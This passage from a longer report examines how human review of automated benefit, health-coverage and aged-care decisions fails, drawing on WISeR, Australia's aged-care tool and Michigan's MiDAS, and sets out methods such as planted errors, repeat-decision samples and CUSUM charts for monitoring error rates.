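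Taking back the fee protects patients only when someone persists in contesting the refusal. If doctors successfully contest 60% of wrongful refusals in the invented example, the contractor still earns an average of $360 for each wrongful refusal and nothing for each correct approval. Repaying a fee also only leaves the contractor with what it would have earned from an approval. Its other reasons to avoid wrongful refusals are the work of handling disputes, a quality score that can cut its fees by at most a tenth, and the risk that CMS will intervene.

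CMS intervened between January and March by writing to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026). The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) draws on this second release of records to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

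The first release of records, about 1,000 pages, showed that two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer, and doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while they waited. These records are good evidence of delay but weaker evidence of wrongful refusal, because one can't tell from a count of refusals how many patients met the coverage rules.

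The fee doesn't explain all the failures either. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was fully functional. A company interested only in its fees is unlikely to have chosen that. Haste is a better explanation, since CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it and declined to postpone.

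Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals. Physicians therefore reversed about 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%, so they were not rubber-stamping them. Either the first stage was refusing many patients who qualified, or patients' doctors were leaving out documents they later supplied. Patients had to wait in both cases. The figures cover a short period in one state.

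Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that federal officials still defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the Medicare pilot "horrendous". *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington State, though the senator opposes the pilot. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts modest effects overall in the first year, because relatively few patients use the services it covers and most of the spending goes on one category, skin substitutes. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot, and a delay of several weeks could do much more damage in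 those cases. On 16 July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines to keep the pilot running (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### How Australia's aged-care assessors lost their override

Under WISeR, a clinician can still approve what the software would refuse. In November 2025, Australia removed a similar power from the people who assess older Australians for home care.

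An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, using up to 11 clinical questionnaires on topics such as memory and mobility. An algorithm then classifies the person based on what they can do, how well their present arrangements meet their needs, and any "compounding factors" that make their case harder than similar ones. The classification determines their funding under the Support at Home programme. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

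The original plan for the tool was reasonable. After a royal commission recommended a single assessment process, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It intended to use them to build the classification system, and to decide after further testing how far a person should keep the final say. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough.

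Taylor Fry's review, which the department later released under freedom of information law, assessed the data for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It called a period without direct effects on funding "prudent". It did not assess whether the system could perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, which it called "out of scope", and Taylor Fry urged the department not to rely solely on the firm's opinions. The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them, and assessors had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

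In October 2025, weeks before a new Aged Care Act took effect, department officials discussed overrides in internal emails. The Act gives the final decision on a classification to an official called an assessment delegate, but the delegate must follow criteria set out in the rules. The department concluded that those rules did not let the delegate choose a classification different from the algorithm's.

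On 31 October, the day before the new system began, the department sent out a revised assessment manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use an override to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department also had talking points for its calls to assessment organisations that day. One question it expected began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and went on to ask how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right. The suggested answer was that the department had built it on more than 22,000 assessments and would monitor it.

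The trial can't support that answer, because a trial that collects data for building an algorithm can't show how well the finished algorithm decides without a person to correct it. This probably explains how officials could cite 22,000 trials while Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". The department has also pointed to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

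The rules for the aged-care tool left out human judgement, whereas in the Targeted Compliance Framework the law required it and the software skipped it. An auditor who checked only whether the software followed the law could therefore have passed the aged-care tool without asking whether anyone was getting too little care.

#### The case for consistency

The department defends the algorithm by arguing that it gives people with similar needs the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Aged-care money is limited, and two assessors may disagree about the same person. Overrides can undermine that consistency, because an assessor might use them more readily for a client with a persistent daughter than for one who lives alone and doesn't complain.

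But consistency only helps people if the results are right. If the algorithm assesses a particular combination of conditions wrongly, it makes the same error for everyone who has them until the rule changes. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* suggests that funding set by the algorithm may be systematically lower than funding set by experts, and points out that no study has examined how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need.

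Open Forum also argues that the 11 questionnaires each have an error rate and that these compound. This is partly right. If each questionnaire had a 5% chance of a wrong result (an invented figure) and an assessor used all 11, about 43% of people would have at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). But many of those errors would not change the classification, and some would cancel out, so this calculation does not give the algorithm's error rate.

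The department also lost information when it removed the override. When assessors can change a result and must give a reason, their changes show where people who have met the client disagree with the algorithm's result. The department promised to monitor outcomes at the same time as it told assessors to accept them. It could have kept much of this information by asking assessors to record what they would have decided, even if their answers didn't alter the funding. Assessors who can change only the inputs may also be tempted to adjust an answer until the tool gives a level that looks right, which would make the records less reliable.

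#### The Ombudsman's findings and the new review route

Complaints soon reached Parliament. In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Ryan later accused the department of blaming assessors for bad results, and notes that the department had forbidden them to correct those results. In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In June the government changed how assessors could correct errors, but HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem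 remains* (2026) judged the change inadequate. The article describes a 91-year-old man who died during the ten months that the algorithm had allowed for his wait. His case shows what is at stake in the priority ranking, but it can't establish how often the ranking is wrong.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The public could not tell how the tool turned answers into classifications, and the Ombudsman said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, one on explanations, review routes and open algorithms, and the other on independent auditing.

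A year earlier, on 19 October 2025, a departmental official had written in an email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The same email acknowledged that the rules did not include the equations for the compounding factors. The model was not a black box to the department, which could explain it. But the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman was still unsure whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

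The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how many people got a wrong one. The report is therefore strong evidence that an important safeguard was missing. It can't support a claim that the algorithm underfunds most people, or that it underfunds hardly any. (In formal reviews that reached a decision, officials changed the result more often than they affirmed it, but people who ask for a review are not a random sample.)

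The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) has broader terms of reference, which include costs to older people and their ability to live safely at home. The committee set 24 November 2026 as its reporting date.

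A route for exceptional cases will help people whose circumstances are obviously unusual, but it will do less for someone with an ordinary case who is classified one level too low. Errors of this kind are the most likely to accumulate unnoticed.

### Automation bias

Even a human check that remains in place can stop working because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's answer without looking for evidence against it. This bias affects conscientious staff as well as lazy ones, because people learn it from experience.

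Suppose a reviewer reads 50 cases a day. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, an error reaches the reviewer about every two days. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 0.1%, one arrives about once a month. Nearly every search for a mistake now finds nothing, and after a few months the reviewer searches less. This is understandable, since agreeing with the software is right 999 times in a thousand. But it means that improving the software has made the reviewer more likely to miss the errors that remain.

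The answer on the screen also shapes what the reviewer looks for. Someone who reads "refuse: insufficient evidence of need" before opening a file will tend to notice what the file lacks. Staff who work from a list of cases the software has flagged can also come to assume that the unflagged ones are fine.

Whole organisations can behave in the same way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) arose from one man's complaint about visas for himself and his family. Its wider lesson was that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. A front-line worker who suspects an error can do little if the next office treats the computer record as final.

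Automation bias and nominal review often occur together, but they need different remedies. Training reviewers to be sceptical won't help if they have only 20 seconds a case, and more time won't help if they already have 20 minutes and still agree with everything.

### Testing a check that remains

An organisation's policy documents usually describe the review it intended to have. To find out what its reviewers actually do, an investigator can measure how long they spend on each case and how often they override the system, test whether they catch planted errors, look at what their screens show, and check what happens to those who disagree.

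#### Time per case

The simplest evidence is in the computer logs, which usually record when a reviewer opened a case and when they signed it off. The investigator should first do several cases personally, reading everything a proper decision requires, and then compare the time this took with the times in the logs.

Cigna, a US health insurer, became the best-known example. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. This took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, whereas ten minutes a claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 28 doctors. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the process helped it pay routine claims faster.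 Patients brought a class action in California in July 2023, and a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed in March 2025.

Few cases are as clear as that. An average of four minutes might mean that reviewers spend four minutes on every file, or ten seconds on most and an hour on a few, so the investigator needs the whole distribution. Long times prove little, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. But nobody can read a 30-page medical record in five seconds, so very short times are much stronger evidence that reviewers aren't reading the files.

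#### Override rate

A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are not checking the decisions, though organisations like to quote it as proof of accuracy. The table shows three invented systems, each with 10,000 decisions, assuming that reviewers never override a correct result.

| Decisions wrong | Share of errors caught | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
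| 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 |

All three have an override rate of 0.6%, even though the first has excellent reviewers and the third is harming 540 people. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be correcting bad software or overriding good decisions. Where rules forbid overrides, as with home support in the aged-care tool, a rate near zero shows only that staff follow the rules.

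The override rate is more useful when the investigator breaks it down by reviewer and over time. If one reviewer overrides 4% of cases and a colleague with the same mix of work overrides none, at least one of them is probably getting it wrong. A rate that falls steadily after launch could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking, and the dates of software updates may help the investigator tell which.

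#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to put some known errors in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. It works like this:

1. Copy some real past cases and alter each so that the software's result is clearly wrong.
2. Put them into the ordinary queue, a few at a time, looking the same as any other case.
3. Record which ones the reviewers correct.
4. Stop every planted case before it can produce a letter, a payment or a refusal.

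If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points. If they catch none of 20, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 14%, which is enough to conclude that the check barely works.

The catch rate also resolves the ambiguity in the override rate:

estimated error rate = override rate ÷ catch rate

If reviewers override 0.6% of decisions and catch 60% of errors, about 1% of decisions are wrong; if they catch only 10% of errors, about 6% are wrong. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that the overrides are correct. Investigators tend to plant errors that are too obvious, such as an applicant born in 1871, which makes reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. It is better to copy errors that past complaints or appeals have exposed.

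Managers should tell reviewers in advance that the queue will contain test cases. This is fairer, and it may counter automation bias by giving them errors to find. The warning may also make reviewers more careful than usual for a few weeks, so a year-long test gives a more accurate result than a two-week one.

#### What the reviewer sees

An investigator should sit beside a reviewer and note what appears on the screen and in what order. A reviewer who sees only a summary, a score or a recommended result can't catch a mistake in the data behind it, such as the housing agency's out-of-date rent. Someone deciding whether a patient needs a scan, for example, has to be able to open the doctor's notes.

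The order matters because of automation bias. One way to measure it is to hide the software's answer in a random set of cases and ask reviewers to decide for themselves. If they agree with the software 99% of the time when they can see its answer and 85% when they can't, the answer is influencing them heavily. This doesn't show who is right when they differ, so someone has to examine those cases separately.

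#### The penalty for disagreeing

Agreeing with an automated decision often takes one click, while overriding it requires a written explanation, a supervisor's signature and a second form. Asking for reasons is sensible, but asking only when reviewers disagree makes agreement the easier choice when they are tired. An investigator can time both processes and compare them.

The aged-care tool still has an override button, but assessors can use it in only a few cases. They must give a reason each time, and the department said it would monitor overrides and raise any outside its guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach". But those organisations hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, and a manager who gets a call from the department about overrides will probably pass the message on to assessors.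 In WISeR, the pressure comes from the fee, because a clinician who approves a request the software would have refused loses their employer a quarter of the spending that a refusal would have averted.

Staff may not describe pressure against overriding the software in front of their managers, so the investigator should speak to them privately and find out what happened to the people who overrode it most often. If those people are still in their jobs and their managers used their reasons to correct the software, the human check is probably real.

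## Monitoring the decisions: records, repeat decisions and warning thresholds

Planted errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but many systems have no reviewers. Their operators still need to know how many decisions are wrong and whether that number is growing. They can log every decision, measure the error rate before automating, have people decide a random sample of cases again each week, and set a threshold for investigating a rise in errors.

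Few organisations have a settled way of monitoring automated decisions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on a review of 87 papers and workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described missing baselines, no agreed thresholds for action, and too few correct answers to check a system against. Their main concern was generative AI, but an agency that calculates benefits faces the same problems.

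### What to log

A good log lets a stranger reconstruct any decision years later. For the tenant whose landlord's file failed to load, the entry for one month might look like this (the details are invented):

| What to log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and date | Rent £640, from the landlord's file of 28 March 2022 |
| Version of the rule or model | Supplement formula 4.2 |
| Output | £212 for September 2025 |
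| Notice | Standard letter, sent 1 September 2025 |
| Any human action | None |

The agency could have found all 4,000 tenants in the first summer by searching its log for rents more than 15 months old. This search requires the log to include the date of each rent, because the amount alone, such as "£640", would not have shown that anything was wrong.

The version number shows which cases a faulty update affected. If the system uses machine learning, the agency should also keep a working copy of each version so that an investigator can run old cases through it. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking staff why they made a decision, but an automated system may keep no record of its reasons. The records of one decision may also be spread across several computers, a problem practitioners described to Rao and colleagues, so they all need the same case number.

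Each entry should identify the person as well as the decision. Otherwise, the records won't show whether six accusations were made against one person or six. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Public (2015), a public broadcaster, reported a professor's concern that MiDAS could send one claimant five or six notices, followed by a separate fraud finding for each.

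Agencies also have to keep logs for longer than the harm lasts. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions may already have deleted records that some carers need to prove they were underpaid. Data protection law limits how long an agency can keep all its records, but the agency could remove the names from a random sample and keep that for longer.

### The baseline

An agency should measure its clerks' error rate before it automates their work, by having people redo a random sample of the clerks' decisions. If it later finds that the software gets 3% of cases wrong, it will know whether the clerks did better. Nobody can reconstruct the clerks' error rate once they have left and their files are gone.

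The simplest baseline is a count of each type of decision. In 2014, MiDAS's first full year, Michigan made more than 26,000 findings of unemployment fraud, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Each finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The jump was a strong reason to read twenty of the files, even though it didn't prove that the findings were wrong. Some of the extra fraud might have been real, because a computer can compare records that clerks never had time to compare.

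### Deciding a sample of cases again

Counting decisions can't show which of them are right. For that, the agency needs a repeat-decision sample, in which trained people decide randomly chosen past cases again without seeing the system's answer:

1. Draw cases at random from the log of all decisions, including those that left a payment unchanged.
2. Remove the system's answer and anything that reveals it, such as the letter to the claimant.
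3. Give each case to two people who work separately.
4. Ask a third person to settle any disagreement.
5. Compare the settled answer with the system's, and record the size and direction of any error.

Cases for review should be chosen at random, because staff tend to pick interesting ones and cases of slow harm usually look routine. Hiding the system's decision from reviewers guards against automation bias. Reviewers who work only from the stored inputs will also repeat any mistake in them, such as a tenant's out-of-date rent, so for some cases they should get fresh evidence from the landlord, the employer or the claimant.

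The second reviewer is there because people make mistakes too. Suppose that the software gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and that each reviewer independently gets 2.5% wrong. A single reviewer would disagree with the software in about 4.4% of cases, and the reviewer would be at fault in more than half of those. An agency that relied on one reviewer would report more than double the true error rate. With two, it would see them disagree with each other in about 5% of cases and know to look more closely. (If both misread the same badly written rule, they will agree and be wrong.)

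A random sample will contain very few people from a small group. If 1% of claimants have irregular pay, a weekly sample of 200 will include about two of them. The agency can oversample by drawing another 20 cases from that group each week. It should report the extra cases separately, because adding them to the main sample would give the group about eleven times its proper weight.

### What Michigan found when it looked again

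MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' and could treat a mismatch as fraud. Northern Express, a local newspaper, described a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the numbers didn't match, and the software treated the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

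The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones, starting with those made without human involvement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings in the first results were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gave the count as 20,965 out of 22,427.

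The full results came in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, the state reversed only about 74% of the rest, so the early batch had an unusually high share of reversals. This is a good reason to choose cases for review at random instead of working through them in order.

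The two groups of cases may not be comparable, so investigators may not have halved the error rate. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them. If it referred the most suspicious ones, more of those claimants would have committed fraud, and the reversal rate would be lower even if the investigators had signed every decision without reading it. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals, and these may not have come equally from both groups.

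Another bias could have the opposite effect, making the 44% understate how much good investigators did. The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out any flagged claimants whom investigators cleared. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to send them a random selection of flagged cases and compare the results with those of the other flagged cases.

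The reviewers also knew that every case had ended in a fraud finding, and they were working during a public scandal, which might have made them more willing to reverse findings. But 85% is still unacceptable after any plausible allowance for this, and 44% is terrible for decisions that an investigator had supposedly examined. If 85% of the findings were wrong from the start, checking twenty random cases in the first month would have revealed about 17 wrong ones.

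### Adding up small excesses

Most faults are much harder to see than MiDAS's. Suppose an agency has people redo 200 cases a week, normally finds four errors, or 2%, and wants to know if the average rises to six. Chance alone will often produce a week with two errors or seven, so a manager who looks at each week separately can't tell bad luck from a system that is getting worse.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by keeping a running total of the excess:

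new total = old total + errors this week − reference value

If the result is below zero, the total goes back to zero. The reference value lies between the normal level and the level to detect:

reference value = (6 − 4) ÷ ln(6 ÷ 4) = 2 ÷ ln(1.5) = 4.93

A count of 4.93 would be equally likely whether the true average was four or six, so a week with five or more errors is evidence of a rise and a week with four or fewer is evidence against one. While the average stays at four, the total tends to fall by 0.93 a week until it reaches zero, but once the average is six, it tends to rise by about 1.07 a week.

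The agency raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. Here is an invented run of eight weeks after a fault, with h set at 10:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Running total | 0.07 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 4.28 | 5.35 | 7.42 | 7.49 | 10.56 |

The alarm goes off in week 8. No single week looks unusual by itself, since even a system working normally would have eight or more errors in about one week in twenty.

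#### Choosing the threshold

On average, the alarm comes about h ÷ 1.07 weeks after the errors rise. A lower threshold is faster but gives more false alarms. These are approximate averages for the same example:

| Threshold | Weeks to detect a rise from 4 to 6 | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.6 | a little over a year |
| 8 | 7.5 | about 3 years |
| 10 | 9.3 | about 7 years |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about a week and makes false alarms roughly a third less frequent. If the agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% means 200 more wrong decisions every week. A threshold of 10 instead of 6 therefore lets through about 750 more wrong decisions before anyone notices. If investigating an alarm means spending an afternoon reading thirty files, the lower threshold is worth one wasted afternoon a year. The higher threshold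 makes more sense if every alarm stops people's payments while staff investigate.

An alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single week has 11 or more errors. This gives a false alarm about as often as a CUSUM with a threshold of 10, but it takes an average of 23 weeks to detect the rise. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar comparison for ordinary measurements, in which a simple chart takes 44 observations and a CUSUM takes about 10. The chapter also describes a way to detect a failed repair sooner, by starting the total at half the threshold after the repair. In its example, this cuts the average detection time from 10.4 observations to 6.4, with only slightly more false alarms.

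An agency that uses different numbers will need its own table. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents a free function that calculates the average time to an alarm for any threshold.

#### When the baseline is uncertain

The figures above assume that the normal level is four. If the agency estimated it from only 12 weeks of data, in which it found 48 errors, the true average could easily be as high as 5.1. At that level, which is above the reference value, the total would climb and raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. A full year of data with the same average would lower that upper limit to about 4.5.

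Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, allow for error in the estimated baseline by setting the threshold as if the true baseline were at the upper limit of the estimate. They tested the method on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. The adjusted chart raised ten alarms, of which nine were real outbreaks and one was false. Without the adjustment, the chart raised 26 alarms, of which 14 were real outbreaks and 12 were false. The unadjusted chart might be the better choice for an agency that can check alarms easily, because it found more real outbreaks.

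A CUSUM detects changes from a baseline, so it won't detect a problem that was already present when the baseline was set. If Michigan had started a chart after launching MiDAS and used the first few months as the baseline, it would have treated an error rate of 85% as normal. The agency therefore has to compare the new system's errors with those of the clerks before it starts the chart.

It also has to decide in advance who will investigate an alarm and who can suspend the system. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had found something odd. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, almost ten months passed between the first warning and the decision to pause cancellations, about four times as long as the CUSUM in the example would take to catch one fault.

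### Cheaper tests, and what they can replace

If each case takes 20 minutes, two reviewers who each redo the same 200 cases a week need about 133 hours between them. Many organisations therefore prefer automatic tests for drift, a gradual change in the data, the population or the rules that makes a once-adequate system less accurate. These tests usually compare this week's inputs, such as claimants' ages and incomes, with those from a reference period. They need no reviewers and can run every night.

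Drift detectors can raise many false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that had not drifted. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into bands and compares the share in each band with the reference period. With 100 records a day, it raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 it did so on fewer than two days, and with 300 or more it raised none. An older statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave almost no false alarms at any size and still detected large changes well. Another method gave equally few false alarms but missed nearly all of the real drift. A supplier's promise of "few false alarms" is therefore of little use without a detection rate.

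A more basic problem is that decisions can become wrong without any change in the inputs. The tenants' rents showed no drift because the file that should have changed them never loaded. When the Australian parliament changed "must" to "may", the job seekers' data stayed the same but the decisions became unlawful. Inputs can also change without causing errors, for example when a new factory changes the income of half a town.

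Some newer methods try to detect only the harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which uses disagreement between plausible models to judge whether performance is deteriorating, without needing the correct answers. It did well on image and healthcare data, but its detection rate varied between runs and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. D3M could provide a helpful early warning, but an agency would be unwise to treat the absence of a warning as proof that performance has not deteriorated.

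A better way to save staff time is to combine a few human decisions with many machine-made ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model judge a large number of cases, and then use the cases with known answers to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form:

estimated error rate = second model's figure for many cases + (true figure − second model's figure) for the checked cases

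Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 3% across 5,000 cases. In the 200 cases that reviewers also checked, the model estimates 2.5% but the reviewers find 4%. Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false alarms holds however poor the second model is, and a better model gives earlier warnings. In an image-recognition test with one true answer for every 15 machine-made ones, the error rate passed the acceptable level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the true answers raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true answers never did. The improvement is modest, and the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, but the failure of the monitor with no true answers is a strong argument for keeping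 at least some human checks.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

All of this assumes that someone can work out the right answer. For a benefit with fixed rules, a reviewer can do so from the file, whether the agency paid the claimant or refused. Predictions are harder to check because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which is known as the selective labels problem. A bank never finds out whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have reoffended.

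Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of those approved repay. It was right about 95% of its approvals, but its records don't show whether the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. The share of all 1,000 decisions that were right could therefore be anywhere from 57%, if all 400 would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for applicants as a whole.

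Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that refused people would have behaved like accepted people with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what an analyst can estimate with and without such an assumption. The assumption fails if the original decision-maker saw something that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. The method also requires people of every kind to have some chance of acceptance. Human officials often meet this requirement by accident, because a lenient official accepts people whom a strict one would refuse, and researchers can learn from the difference. Software with a fixed cut-off refuses everyone below it, so automation can remove the variation that would reveal its mistakes.

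Analysts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to predict them and then compares how the system treats different groups. This takes little effort, but a model trained on accepted people may be wrong about refused people in ways that distort the comparison. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes remain unknown because of how doctors treated them. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and doctors' opinions about what would have happened to the rest. Those opinions can be wrong, and keeping the two sets of results separate lets readers see which results depend on them.

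The most convincing evidence comes from accepting a few refused people at random. If the lender approves 20 of its 400 refusals and 14 repay, its best estimate is that 70% of the refused would have repaid, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. If it does this every month for a year, the margin falls to about six points. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but that is a reasonable cost of finding out whether it is wronging thousands of people. Releasing dangerous defendants at random would be much harder to justify, and expert judgement may be the best option there.

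### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes a prediction comes true because someone acted on it. For example, an employment service's software might label some job seekers as unlikely to find work. If advisers then give them less training, fewer of them find jobs, and the software appears highly accurate. The opposite can also happen. If a correct warning leads staff to help someone and this prevents the predicted harm, the software appears to have been wrong. Researchers call predictions with either effect performative.

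*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change people's behaviour and also determine whose outcomes are observed. In one of its examples, whichever of a range of models the decision-maker deploys, it sees outcomes only for people with one particular characteristic, and those outcomes are all good. It would therefore find no reason in its data to doubt the model it had picked. Retraining on the latest accepted cases doesn't help, because those cases contain no information about anyone else.

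To separate the prediction from its effects, the employment service could ignore the label for a random few. Suppose that 20% of the people labelled "unlikely" find work within six months, but 30% do so in a randomly chosen group whom advisers treat normally. Withholding help has then cost the others ten percentage points, and part of the software's apparent accuracy was its own doing. Because the service gives this group more help than usual, the experiment is easy to defend. (Following people for longer, through tax or health records, can reveal effects that a six-month test would miss.)

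### Harm confined to a small group

An overall error rate can barely move while a small group suffers badly. Suppose a software update at the agency that checks 200 cases a week starts to misread irregular pay, raising the error rate from 2% to 50% for the 1% of claimants who have it. The main sample contains about two of these people each week, so the expected number of errors rises only from 4 to 4.96 a week, just above the reference value of 4.93. The running total would drift up by 0.03 a week, and an alarm at a threshold of 10 would take around seven months and depend mostly on chance.

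With 20 extra cases from the group each week, the agency would expect errors in that group to rise from fewer than one to about ten, so it would see the problem in the first week.

Monitoring every group separately also has a drawback. If the agency keeps 20 charts and each gives a false alarm every seven years, the agency will get a false alarm about every four months. It could accept that, or raise the thresholds and find real faults later. It makes sense to start with the circumstances the software is most likely to handle wrongly, such as irregular pay, shared custody or a recent move, because these are often more informative than the age and sex categories that agencies already report. Staff should also look at what the errors in the main sample have in common, since the worst-affected group may be one that nobody thought to list.

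### The wrong target, measured accurately

Reviewers who repeat a sample of decisions can also find no errors in a system that is harming thousands of people, if they apply the same faulty rules as the software. Reviewers following Robodebt's method of averaging income would have calculated exactly the same debts. Reviewers using the UK department's old guidance on carers' earnings would have agreed that almost nobody qualified for averaging.

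Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops gave two reasons why this happens. People tend to measure the data they already have, and a measure becomes less reliable once staff have a target to meet. For example, an agency with a target for fraud findings has little reason to check whether each case is really fraud.

The agency can fix this by writing the reviewers' question from the law and the purpose of the scheme, without looking at the software's specification, and having someone outside the agency check it. It can also look for questions it has got wrong in decisions that tribunals have overturned.

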